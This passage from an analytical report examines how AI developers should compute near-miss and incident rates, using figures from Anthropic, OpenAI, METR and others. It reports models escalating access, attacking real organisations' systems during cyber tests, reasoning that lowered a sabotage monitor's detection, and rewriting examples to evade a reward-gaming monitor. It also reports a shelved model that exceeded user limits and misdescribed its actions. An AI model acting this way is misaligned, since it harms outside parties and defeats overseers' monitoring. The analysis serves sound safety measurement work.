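Neither group changed. Researchers went on filing 220 reports per 1,000 and everyone else went on filing 20. The overall rate fell because the company hired mostly salespeople, lawyers and support staff, which cut researchers from half of the workforce to 30 percent. The overall rate is an average of the two group rates, weighted by the size of each group:

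**year 1: 0.5 × 220 + 0.5 × 20 = 120**

**year 2: 0.3 × 220 + 0.7 × 20 = 80**

Public health has long had the same problem with death rates. A town full of pensioners will have more deaths per 1,000 people than a university town even if its residents are healthier at every age. The usual remedy is direct standardisation, which applies each population's group rates to one fixed mix of groups. With year 1's staff mix as the standard, the developer's year 2 rate is:

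**0.5 × 220 + 0.5 × 20 = 120**

The whole fall disappears. The method would also show when a company's overall rate had stayed steady only because it had hired many researchers, even though each group was reporting less.

The choice of standard mix doesn't affect the trend here because neither group's rate changed. It can reverse the trend when the groups' rates move in opposite directions. Suppose the rate for researchers had risen from 220 to 240 reports per 1,000 and the rate for other staff had fallen from 20 to 10. With year 1's mix, the standardised rate rises from 120 to 125. With year 2's mix, it falls from 80 to 79. Both calculations are correct, so a company could pick whichever it liked. It should fix the standard in advance and publish the group rates next to the combined one.

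Chance also limits what the company can learn from standardised rates. If staff file reports independently of one another, the standardised year 2 rate of 120 has a 95 percent interval of about 101 to 139. The year 1 rate is about as uncertain, so the standardised rate would have to change by roughly 29 per 1,000, or a quarter, before the company could be fairly confident that chance wasn't the cause. Dividing staff into smaller groups makes each rate noisier. With 160 reports across twenty teams, the average would be eight per team, and a team's count could easily fall from eight to five and rise again with no change in anyone's behaviour.

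The method corrects only for the groups it uses. At least half of the developer's year 2 staff were new, and recent arrivals may not know the form exists or may hesitate to use it. If they report less than longer-serving colleagues, the company would need to split by length of service as well as by department. Staff who move between teams cause a similar problem. Anonymous reports can't be assigned to a group unless the reporter names a department, and according to OpenAI's policy, the company can't identify a person from the anonymous line's metadata. The simplest solution is to put reports of unknown origin in a separate row, because leaving them out would make the most nervous teams appear to report the least.

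Dividing by eligible reporters avoids part of this work. If only researchers could see near misses, the developer would divide their reports by 500 and then 600 and get 220 both times. But other staff filed 38 reports over the two years, so some of them evidently see near misses too. For example, a lawyer using an agent to sort contracts may see it try to email one to the wrong client. As agents spread to new departments, the number of eligible reporters can grow without any hiring, and a list of job titles from year 1 will be out of date by year 2. Access records are a better guide, and the company can use them to count everyone who used an agent or could open its transcripts during the period.

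### When agents do most of the work

Anthropic's figures for its own research show how quickly the amount of work done per employee can change. In September 2026, the company released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it uses its compute.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software screens every action before the agent carries it out. It assessed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is more than 21,000 blocked decisions, some of which were probably harmless.

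A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends roughly 50 of the highest-priority cases, or about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, to human reviewers.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" refers to the fourth level on a scale by the research institute Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At that level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under a person's supervision. Scripps News describes the person as mainly reviewing and approving the result, not guiding each step. Someone who approves a finished piece of code may not know that the agent tried to use a colleague's password while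 writing it.

The 26 percent is a rough figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Outside access hasn't settled the matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In any case, the figure is a share of work, so it doesn't follow that people miss 26 percent of near misses.

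Growth like this makes reports per employee an even worse measure of hazard. At the fictional developer, agent actions per researcher rose from 2 million to 33 million, while reports per researcher stayed at 0.22. If the hazard per action had stayed the same, near misses per researcher would have risen nearly 17-fold, and the reporting rate would not have shown the increase.

The rate still measures willingness to report only if each person notices about as many near misses as before. Suppose 1,000 researchers noticed 440 near misses in year 1 and reported half of them, a rate of 220 per 1,000 researchers. If they were already reading as many transcripts as they had time for, they might notice 440 again in year 2, however many agents were running. An unchanged rate would then mean that their willingness to report had not changed. But if better tools helped them notice 880, the same 220 reports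 would mean that they had reported only a quarter.

Limited attention seems the more likely case at present. The Decoder describes human code review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and the 50 cases a week that reach human reviewers are a tiny part of what the software flags. Such a queue can largely determine the number of reports. If reviewers learn of near misses mainly through the queue, and the company doubles the number of reviewers without sending more cases to the queue, each reviewer will see half as many cases and reports per reviewer will halve.

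The company knows which cases it sends people, so it can divide their reports by the number of real near misses among those cases. This is better than dividing by headcount because it comes close to the ideal denominator for willingness to report, which is the number of near misses people noticed. The company still needs headcount for staff who come across near misses in their ordinary work, where no such record exists.

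The problem becomes extreme in one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000. At 120 reports per 1,000 staff a year, a company of 10,000 files 1,200 reports. If 100 people did the same work and still noticed and reported the same near misses, they would file 12 each, and the rate would be a hundred times higher with no change in hazard or willingness to report. In practice they would probably notice far fewer. Comparing the two companies by reports per employee would mainly measure how much work each had given to agents.

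### Contractors, outside evaluators and agents that file reports

The denominator should include the same groups of people as the count. Suppose 500 contractors at the fictional developer filed another 60 reports in year 2. Dividing all 220 reports by the 2,000 employees gives 110 per 1,000, which is wrong because it includes the contractors' reports but not the contractors. Dividing by all 2,500 people gives 88. Separate rates, 80 for employees and 120 for contractors, are better still because the two groups do different work and may have different reasons for not reporting.

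OSHA requires employers to record injuries to temporary workers they supervise day to day, and to include those workers' hours, even if an agency pays them. By the same reasoning, a developer should count contractors who test models under its direction as eligible reporters if they can file reports.

That condition can be hard to check. OpenAI's concerns policy covers employees, interns, the extended workforce and anyone else providing services to the company. But under the policy, the extended workforce should report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. News accounts describe the September framework as open to "any employee". A contractor who sees an AI agent misbehave might reasonably be unsure which rule applies, and a report made to a staffing agency may reach OpenAI late or never. The policy also covers "agents", almost certainly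 in the legal sense of people who act on the company's behalf.

Outside evaluators are harder to classify. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. It plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, and their duties will include reporting incidents. Because they are well placed to see near misses and their job is to look for problems, a handful of them could file more reports than hundreds of engineers. Anthropic should count their reports separately, because combining them with employees' reports would make employees look more forthcoming than they are.

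The denominator should exclude AI agents. Reports that an agent files on its own initiative belong with monitor alerts, since no person chose to file them. Employees vary in their willingness to report, but a single change to the agents' instructions can make thousands of them start or stop reporting on the same day. The number of agents is also unstable, because a company can start 10,000 more in the morning and shut them down a few hours later.

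Including agents' reports would greatly change the staff rate. Suppose the fictional developer's agents filed 840 reports in year 2 and its staff filed 160. Dividing all 1,000 reports by the 2,000 staff gives 500 per 1,000, more than six times the true staff rate of 80. If the company also added 30,000 agents to the denominator, the rate would drop to 31. Dividing the agents' reports by the number of trajectories is better because it measures how often an agent's task leads to a report.

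In a mixed case that will probably become common, an agent drafts a report and an engineer decides whether to send it. This counts as a staff report because the engineer makes the choice. But approving a draft in ten seconds avoids most of the effort of filing, so the company should expect its reporting rate to jump when it introduces the tool, even if staff feel no freer to speak than before.

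## Dividing by training runs, compute or releases

Reports per employee measure, at best, how readily people report. A company has to divide reports by the amount of development work to learn how hazardous that work is. Training runs, compute and releases all measure that work, but dividing by each can give very different results. The fictional developer's reports rose per training run but fell per release and per unit of compute.

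### What counts as one training run

Developers train a large language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, and software rewards the attempts that score well. Each attempt is called an episode, and a task together with its tools and scoring code is called an environment.

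The number of training runs is a good denominator for mistakes that people make when they set up a run, such as connecting it to the wrong network. Engineers make these setup choices about once per run, so doubling the number of runs doubles the chances for a mistake. The number of runs is a much worse denominator for the model's behaviour during RL, because one run may contain ten thousand episodes and another ten million.

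Small experiments can make up most of a count of training runs. Suppose the fictional developer's 220 runs in year 2 exclude any shorter than a day. If an automated search for good training settings added 5,000 runs of a few minutes each, counting them would cut the rate from 0.73 reports per run to 0.03.

The rate also depends on whether each training stage counts as a separate run. Suppose 20 of the 220 runs built large models, each through pre-training and three RL stages. If every stage counts as a run, those 20 become 80, the total becomes 280, and the rate is 0.57. A company that adopted this rule in year 2 but did not recalculate year 1's rate of 0.60 would report a 5 percent fall instead of a 21 percent rise.

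It is harder to decide whether a restarted run counts as one run or two. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company restarted a large RL run on 28 August 2026, having paused it while setting stricter requirements for the training environment. It was one run in that OpenAI was continuing earlier work. But if engineers had to configure its controls again, they had a second opportunity to make a mistake, so it should count as two runs when calculating the rate of set-up errors.

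A consistent rule would be to count a new run whenever engineers launch a stage with a new configuration, and to count a restart after a crash as part of the old run if nothing has changed. Short experiments belong in a separate row.

### When reward code could read the model's reasoning

An error at Anthropic shows what a count per run leaves out. The company's models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. If the software that assigns rewards can read this text, it may penalise a model for admitting that it plans to cheat. The model may then learn to cheat without admitting it, and people who monitor its reasoning would lose a warning sign.

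In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of RL episodes. The error was limited to three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a figure of 7.8 percent.

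This is one fault if grouped by cause and four if counted by model. If a company had trained ten models that year, it could accurately report either 0.1 faults per model or 40 percent of models affected. Neither figure would measure how much of the training the fault had affected.

The share of episodes affected shows how much of the training an error reached, so it separates errors that look identical in a count per run. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that an earlier, independent error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples. Each error adds one to the count for that model, but the later one affected at least 800 times as large a share of its training.

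However, a larger share doesn't always mean more damage. The smaller error could still have affected the model's behaviour because it came near the end of training, which the post describes as a particularly influential stage.

A percentage can also hide a large absolute number. While training GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI mistakenly let the models that grade attempts read the reasoning in 1.5 percent of trajectories. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the total amount of RL is plausibly enormous. Even a tiny fraction of it could exceed the training in almost any experiment on how quickly a model's reasoning becomes unreliable.

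The reviewer also couldn't tell whether the 1.5 percent referred to all of the model's RL or only part of it. If that part were a tenth, the share of the whole would be 0.15 percent. A share of episodes therefore needs a stated total, like any other rate.

OpenAI found its error by building software to detect the problem and scanning earlier runs. It then retrained another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, to test whether the exposure had done harm. A company that divides near misses by training runs would add such a retraining run to its denominator, so investigating a near miss would slightly lower the rate.

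### Whether the training error was a near miss

These errors may have been near misses, or they may have done real damage. Anthropic thinks its error may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. One reader of the Alignment Forum post objected that the model's reasoning had no effect on the reward on tasks such as office work, where software only checks whether the model finished the job. Another replied that a reward model could easily penalise a stated intention to cheat, even on such tasks. Redwood Research's reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused him.

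The October definitions from NIST, NSA and CISA don't settle whether the error counts as a near-miss. No agent took an uninstructed action, so the error was not a control incident. It could still be a control near-miss if weaker monitoring made such an incident reasonably foreseeable. A developer that looks only for misbehaving agents would not count the error.

### Environments and episodes as alternatives to runs

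For this kind of error, the number of environments may be a better denominator than the number of runs. The Alignment Forum post speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that each could have made the same mistake. If each environment independently has a 1 percent chance of containing it, the chance that a run contains at least one faulty environment is:

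**1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of environments**

That comes to about 10 percent for a run with 10 environments and 95 percent for a run with 300. Faults per run would rise steeply as training became more varied, even if engineers built the environments just as carefully as before, while faults per environment would stay the same.

Counts that use this denominator can also include mistakes that a company catches before training. Anthropic checks its training environments in advance for flaws, including ones that would let a model collect rewards without doing the task properly. It found and fixed many problems this way before training Mythos Preview, but missed some flawed environments. A count of faults in completed runs would include only the flaws that were missed.

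The chance of noticing a fault depends on how widespread it is. The Alignment Forum post suggests that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have exposed the 8 percent error. The probability of finding at least one affected sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 percent. For an error in 0.01 percent of samples, it is about 1 percent. A company that relies on such checks will tend to record only its widespread faults.

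Episodes are the natural denominator for what the model does during training. *Section 4a*, a third-party digest of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that monitoring flagged attempts to escalate access, such as reaching a command line from a restricted interface, in about 0.2 percent of training episodes. At that rate, a run of 1 million episodes would produce about 2,000 flagged cases and a run of 10 million about 20,000, so dividing by runs would make the longer one look ten times as hazardous.

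Even this rate depends on detection. Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on realistic examples of models gaming their rewards. The component detected about 90 percent of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. Mythos Preview also repeatedly rewrote examples that the monitor reliably caught, using the monitor's reasoning as feedback, and about 40 percent of these fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train its models against the monitor. A lower rate of flagged episodes in a later model could still mean either that the model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

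### FLOP, chip-hours and the amount of work

Compute is commonly measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and a training run's FLOP count is the total number of calculations it takes. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Faster chips do more FLOP per chip-hour, so the ratio between the two units changes whenever a company upgrades its hardware.

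Suppose a training run takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips that perform 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour need a million chip-hours, whereas chips 2.5 times as fast need 400,000. If two near misses occur during the run with either kind of chip, the rate per FLOP is the same, but the rate per million chip-hours is 2 on the slower chips and 5 on the faster ones. Chip-hours are a sensible denominator for overheating and other hardware faults, because a chip can fail at any time while it runs, but they have a much weaker connection to what a model does.

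Compute doesn't measure how many chances for error there were. One training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute as 1,000 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each. If engineers make a serious set-up mistake in 2 percent of runs, the experiments will produce about 20 mistakes and the large run will most likely produce none. A company that moved its compute from experiments to one large run could therefore report far fewer near misses per FLOP without becoming any more careful.

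Near misses per FLOP depend on how the compute is used. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. A model in pre-training only predicts text, so it has no opportunity to misuse a tool. If post-training compute grew tenfold, total compute would rise from 101 units to 110, or 9 percent, while the number of episodes in which the model could act might rise tenfold. Near misses per FLOP would then increase about ninefold, even if the hazard per episode stayed the same.

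Efficiency gains can also raise the number of near misses per dollar of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With newer techniques, the same spending on post-training could achieve the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. If each project had ten near misses, the cheaper one would have about nine times as many per dollar, and a reader might mistake the efficiency gain for a decline in safety.

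### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model probably took more than the one before it. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because it faced pressure from competitors and scaling the new techniques to a larger model would have taken too long.

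The estimate covers only the final training run. Total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Using press reports and projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. If the company had recorded 50 near misses in each year, the rate per dollar would have fallen by 44 percent, but the rate per unit of compute in each flagship model's final run would have risen.

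Total compute is a more defensible denominator than compute for final training runs alone, because people and agents can make mistakes in experiments as well as in final runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reporting that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. A denominator limited to final runs would leave out most of that compute. It is still unclear what the total should include, because a large model can generate training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's.

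Outsiders have less information for estimating the compute used by the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, but made that forecast about a year before GPT-6 Astra came out, so it is not an estimate of what OpenAI used. Redwood Research notes that the scale of RL compute is commercially sensitive.

### Compute as a measure of what is at stake

Compute is more useful for judging how much a near miss matters. A company that spends a large part of its annual compute on one model presumably expects it to be among its most capable, and a loss of control over a more capable model could do more harm. Suppose the fictional developer's largest run used 3 of the 5 units of compute in year 2, and its engineers found that they had left a hole in the network filter throughout. That run is one of 220, or 0.5 percent of runs, but it accounts for 60 percent of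 the year's compute:

**share of compute affected = compute in runs with a near miss ÷ total compute**

This figure doesn't measure how often faults occur. It would be 60 percent whether the run had one fault or ten, and it would drop to almost nothing if the same fault occurred in 50 small experiments instead. A company could publish it alongside the number of faults per run.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to the stakes, since GPT-5 outperforms a model that probably took more compute to train. Direct tests of capability are better where they exist. After running internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer could list its near misses by the capability level of the model involved.

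### One model released under two names

It can be unclear what counts as one release, even though releases are public and so seem easier to count than training runs. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's own documents support counting such a pair as either one release or two.

Anthropic published a single system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, for the previous pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card reported how well Mythos 5 resisted malicious attacks when acting as an agent and applied the result "by extension" to Fable 5, which treats the two as one model. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, Anthropic describes its decision as one to release the model with a specific set of safeguards. By that description, the same model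 released with two sets of safeguards would count as two releases.

Whether two released versions of the same model should count as one release or two in the denominator depends on the near miss. If the model itself tends to exceed its instructions, both versions share that tendency and should count as one. If a filter in one version almost lets through a dangerous request, they should count as two, because the other version may not have that filter.

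Developers counting releases also have to decide whether to include limited-access models. Anthropic's launches between February and September 2026 include Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 pair, Sonnet 5, the 5.1 pair, and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes that model as the company's most capable general-access model. Mythos Preview is more capable, so it was not on general access.

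| Counting rule | Releases on this list | Rate if there were 45 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Models on general access | 8 | 5.6 per release |
| Distinct models | 9 | 5.0 per release |
| Model names | 11 | 4.1 per release |

A release can also happen in steps. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, and reserved its strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Each step exposed the model to different people and risks, but most readers would call it one release.

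### The model that OpenAI shelved

According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had aimed to launch it in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company's tests found that the model completed complex tasks better than before but was worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also described what it had done less reliably.

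The decision could be called a near miss, because OpenAI stopped a model that might have caused harm if released on schedule, or routine, because release tests exist to stop unsuitable models. If the company records it as a near miss, the count rises by one and the number of releases doesn't change. A developer that shelved every model it tested in a year would have near misses but no releases, so its rate per release couldn't be calculated.

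Suppose a developer considers 12 models for release in a year, and three have serious faults. A lax check stops one of the three, so the developer releases 11 models, for a rate of 0.09 stops per release. A strict check stops all three, so it releases nine, for a rate of 0.33. The rate nearly quadruples because the check works better, and each extra stop both raises the count and lowers the denominator.

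Many near misses in development are not tied to any release. OpenAI says in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* that the research model that reached a public chatbot on 20 September was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A release count is also a poor denominator when incidents occur before the model is finished. Nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic recorded with Mythos Preview occurred on earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

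### Counting decisions to release

Release decisions are a better denominator than releases for problems that release checks catch, because they include the models a company turns down. In the example of the 12 models, the lax check stops 8 percent and the strict check stops 25 percent. The figure still rises when the check improves, but the denominator no longer exaggerates the change by shrinking.

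Decisions should also leave a clear record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes how specialist teams tested the final release candidate and several snapshots (copies of the model from different points in training). A separate team reviewed their findings, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy then determined which safety standard the model required. A developer could count one decision each time the responsible officials rule on a candidate with a particular set of safeguards. Tests of earlier snapshots wouldn't count by themselves.

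Under this rule, GPT-6.1 Astra adds one decision and no release. The 5.1 pair adds two decisions if officials ruled on each set of safeguards. If OpenAI resumes work on the model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and submits an improved version, that adds another decision. The rule has a loophole, since managers could abandon a troubled model before formal review and leave no decision to count. Recording every candidate when the company first schedules its launch would mostly close this loophole.

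Some of the most important decisions come before any public release. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models (*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*). Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before allowing broader internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. These decisions belong in a separate row from public launches because they involve different people, controls and possible harms.

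The numbers are still too small to give a precise rate. If a company stops three of its 12 candidates, the 95 percent interval around the 25 percent rate runs from about 5 to 57 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share stopped from 10 to 20 percent, the company would need about 200 decisions before the change and 200 after it. At 12 decisions a year, each set would take more than 16 years to collect. A developer can learn more by publishing each decision with the problem found and the stage at which it was found.

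## Dividing by evaluation runs or evaluation hours

Developers run evaluations far more often than they decide on releases, so dividing by evaluations can give much more precise rates. Each run also leaves a record that the company can search later. Anthropic published the results of two such searches in 2026, and the rates calculated from them differ by a factor of thousands.

### Anthropic's two searches

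After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

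Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an evaluation company that several developers use. In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same task and attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model each caused one of the other two incidents.

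In September Anthropic published a longer assessment. While gathering material for METR in August, the company had noticed that its July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The count excludes less severe cases, some of which Anthropic described in an October report.

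These four events went beyond near misses, because the models got into real systems. The arithmetic would be the same for near misses.

| Count | Denominator | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 per 47,002 runs | How often did tests with possible internet access lead to a separate incident? |
| 6 affected runs | 141,006 runs | 1 per 23,501 runs | How often did a single run of such a test end in a break-in? |
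| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 per 120 million transcripts | How rare were serious incidents among all the records scanned? |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts | 1 per 2.3 million transcripts | How many flagged records did Claude review for each incident found? |

The 481 million transcripts come from Anthropic's security research team, reinforcement learning environments, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and other sources. Most of them probably gave the model no reason to attack anything. The rate of 1 per 120 million is useful for judging whether Anthropic's records contain many undiscovered break-ins, but it doesn't show how likely a model is to break in when it has the opportunity.

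The count of 9.2 million transcripts depends on how Anthropic tuned the first scan. If the scan had flagged half as many and still caught all four incidents, the rate would have doubled with no change in safety. The rate therefore measures the search's efficiency, which matters to whoever pays for the review.

### Counting only runs in which the event was possible

The total of 141,006 runs is the closest of the three to a measure of exposure, because Anthropic chose runs that might have had internet access. A model in a properly sealed environment can't break into a real company's website, however badly it behaves. Adding a million sealed runs to the denominator would therefore lower the rate without adding any information about the model.

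Which runs are exposed depends on the event being counted. According to an editor's note in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Anthropic says the models did not "escape" their test environment. The connection was already open. Sealed runs are the right denominator for a count of escape attempts, since a model can try to break out of any of them, but they don't belong in the denominator for attacks through an open connection.

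A developer can still learn something from the total number of runs if it splits the overall rate into two parts:

**affected runs ÷ all runs = (exposed runs ÷ all runs) × (affected runs ÷ exposed runs)**

The first part shows how well engineers isolate the tests, and the second shows how the models behave when that isolation fails. A developer might have 100,000 runs in one year, of which 2,000 have an accidental internet connection and 20 end in an attack on an outside system. The next year it might again have 100,000 runs, but only 200 with a connection and 4 that end in an attack.

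| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of all runs | 2% | 0.2% |
| Affected share of exposed runs | 1% | 2% |
| Affected share of all runs | 0.02% | 0.004% |

The overall rate fell by 80 percent because engineers closed nine in ten connections. The overall rate doesn't show that the models became twice as likely to attack when they had a connection.

Anthropic weighted these parts differently in its two accounts. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it reached was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. On the July view, the number to watch is the share of environments with a faulty connection, but on the September view the models' behaviour in exposed runs matters too.

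A developer should define exposure by how engineers set a run up, such as whether it had a connection, and write the definition down before looking at the results. Otherwise it can keep narrowing the exposed group until only the runs that went wrong are left and the rate is 100 percent. For example, all four incidents happened in tests that Irregular built, so Anthropic could count only those tests. If 5,000 of the 141,006 runs were Irregular's, the six affected runs would come to 1 in 833. That would be a fair figure for the risk in those tests, but Anthropic would be choosing the group after learning where the incidents were.

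### Counting only what the company searched

The July count and denominator match because Anthropic found the three incidents among the 141,006 runs it divides by. The fourth incident came from the missed set of transcripts, which that denominator leaves out, so dividing four by 141,006 to get 1 in 35,252 would be wrong.

The correct denominator is 141,006 runs plus the number of runs in the missed set, which Anthropic's post doesn't give. The combined rate would be 1 incident per 37,752 runs if the missed set held 10,000 runs, and 1 per 60,252 if it held 100,000. With the fourth incident included, Anthropic's tests look more hazardous than they did in July if the missed set held fewer than 47,002 runs, and less hazardous if it held more.

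The count also depends on how carefully a company searches. Anthropic began the July review on a Thursday and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It missed a set because it relied on an AI agent to search, partly so that it could disclose quickly. The September search covered about 3,400 times as many records, but the first scan could only check for simple signs such as addresses, so a break-in whose transcript contained none would not have reached the second review.

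The wider search found all four known incidents, which is weak evidence that it works. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so it could easily have looked for features they happened to share.

A transcript can pass through a review without really being examined, as a test of another of Anthropic's monitoring systems shows. The system uses a Claude model to look for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. When Anthropic ran it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50 percent.

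A developer can measure this weakness by mixing, say, 100 transcripts of staged near misses into the records and checking how many the search finds. If it finds 60, the count of real near misses probably needs multiplying by about 1.7, provided the staged cases are as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Why runs and transcripts don't mix

In September Anthropic referred to the July runs as "roughly 141,000 transcripts", so in that set one run seems to equal one transcript. The 481 million transcripts, however, include logs from subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of a task, so a single run can produce many transcripts.

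If a developer sees one affected run in every 10,000 and the main agent works alone, the rate is also one affected run per 10,000 transcripts. If the main agent starts nine subagents in each run, each run produces ten transcripts, and the same share of affected runs becomes one per 100,000 transcripts. A software update that added those subagents would appear to cut the hazard by 90 percent.

July's 1 incident per 47,002 runs and September's 1 per 120 million transcripts differ in their units, the kinds of activity they include and the depth of the search, so it would be wrong to compare them and conclude that the risk was 2,600 times lower than Anthropic had thought. Dividing the seven affected runs by 481 million transcripts would also be wrong, because a run that left several transcripts would count once in the numerator and several times in the denominator.

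The simplest remedy is to label every log with the identifier of its run. The developer can then count each run once, however many agents took part.

### Repeated runs of one faulty task

Opus 4.7's four affected runs provide less than four times the evidence of one, because they were all attempts at the same task, with the same open connection and the same poorly chosen company name. Those faults made another attempt likely to go the same way, so the number of affected runs depended heavily on how many times Anthropic happened to repeat the task.

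The uncertainty around the July rate depends on what we assume is independent. The 95 percent intervals below assume that the events in each row occurred independently.

| Unit treated as independent | Count | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected run | 6 | 1 per 23,501 runs | 1 per 11,000 to 1 per 64,000 |
| Incident | 3 | 1 per 47,002 runs | 1 per 16,000 to 1 per 228,000 |
| Underlying fault | 1 | 1 per 141,006 runs | 1 per 25,000 to 1 per 5.6 million |

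The last row treats the misunderstanding with Irregular as a single fault behind all three incidents, as Anthropic's July account does. If that is right, the 141,006 runs contain only one independent event, and the rate of such faults could be almost anything. The first row looks the most precise only because it does not account for what the runs had in common.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If a developer runs each task *m* times, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task, then:

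**effective number of runs = actual runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

When *ρ* is 0, repeated runs are independent, so the effective number of runs is the total number. When *ρ* is 1, all runs of a task have the same outcome, so the effective number is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, 50 runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the developer's 5,000 runs give only as much information about the overall rate as 318 independent runs. Adding tasks would improve the estimate much faster than repeating the old ones.

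Repeating a task still helps show what a model usually does in that situation. In July Anthropic noted that its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. The company took this as some cause for cautious optimism about newer models. It later replayed the run many times from the point where the model had stopped, for up to ten further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5 percent of the replays, so the original run was probably lucky.

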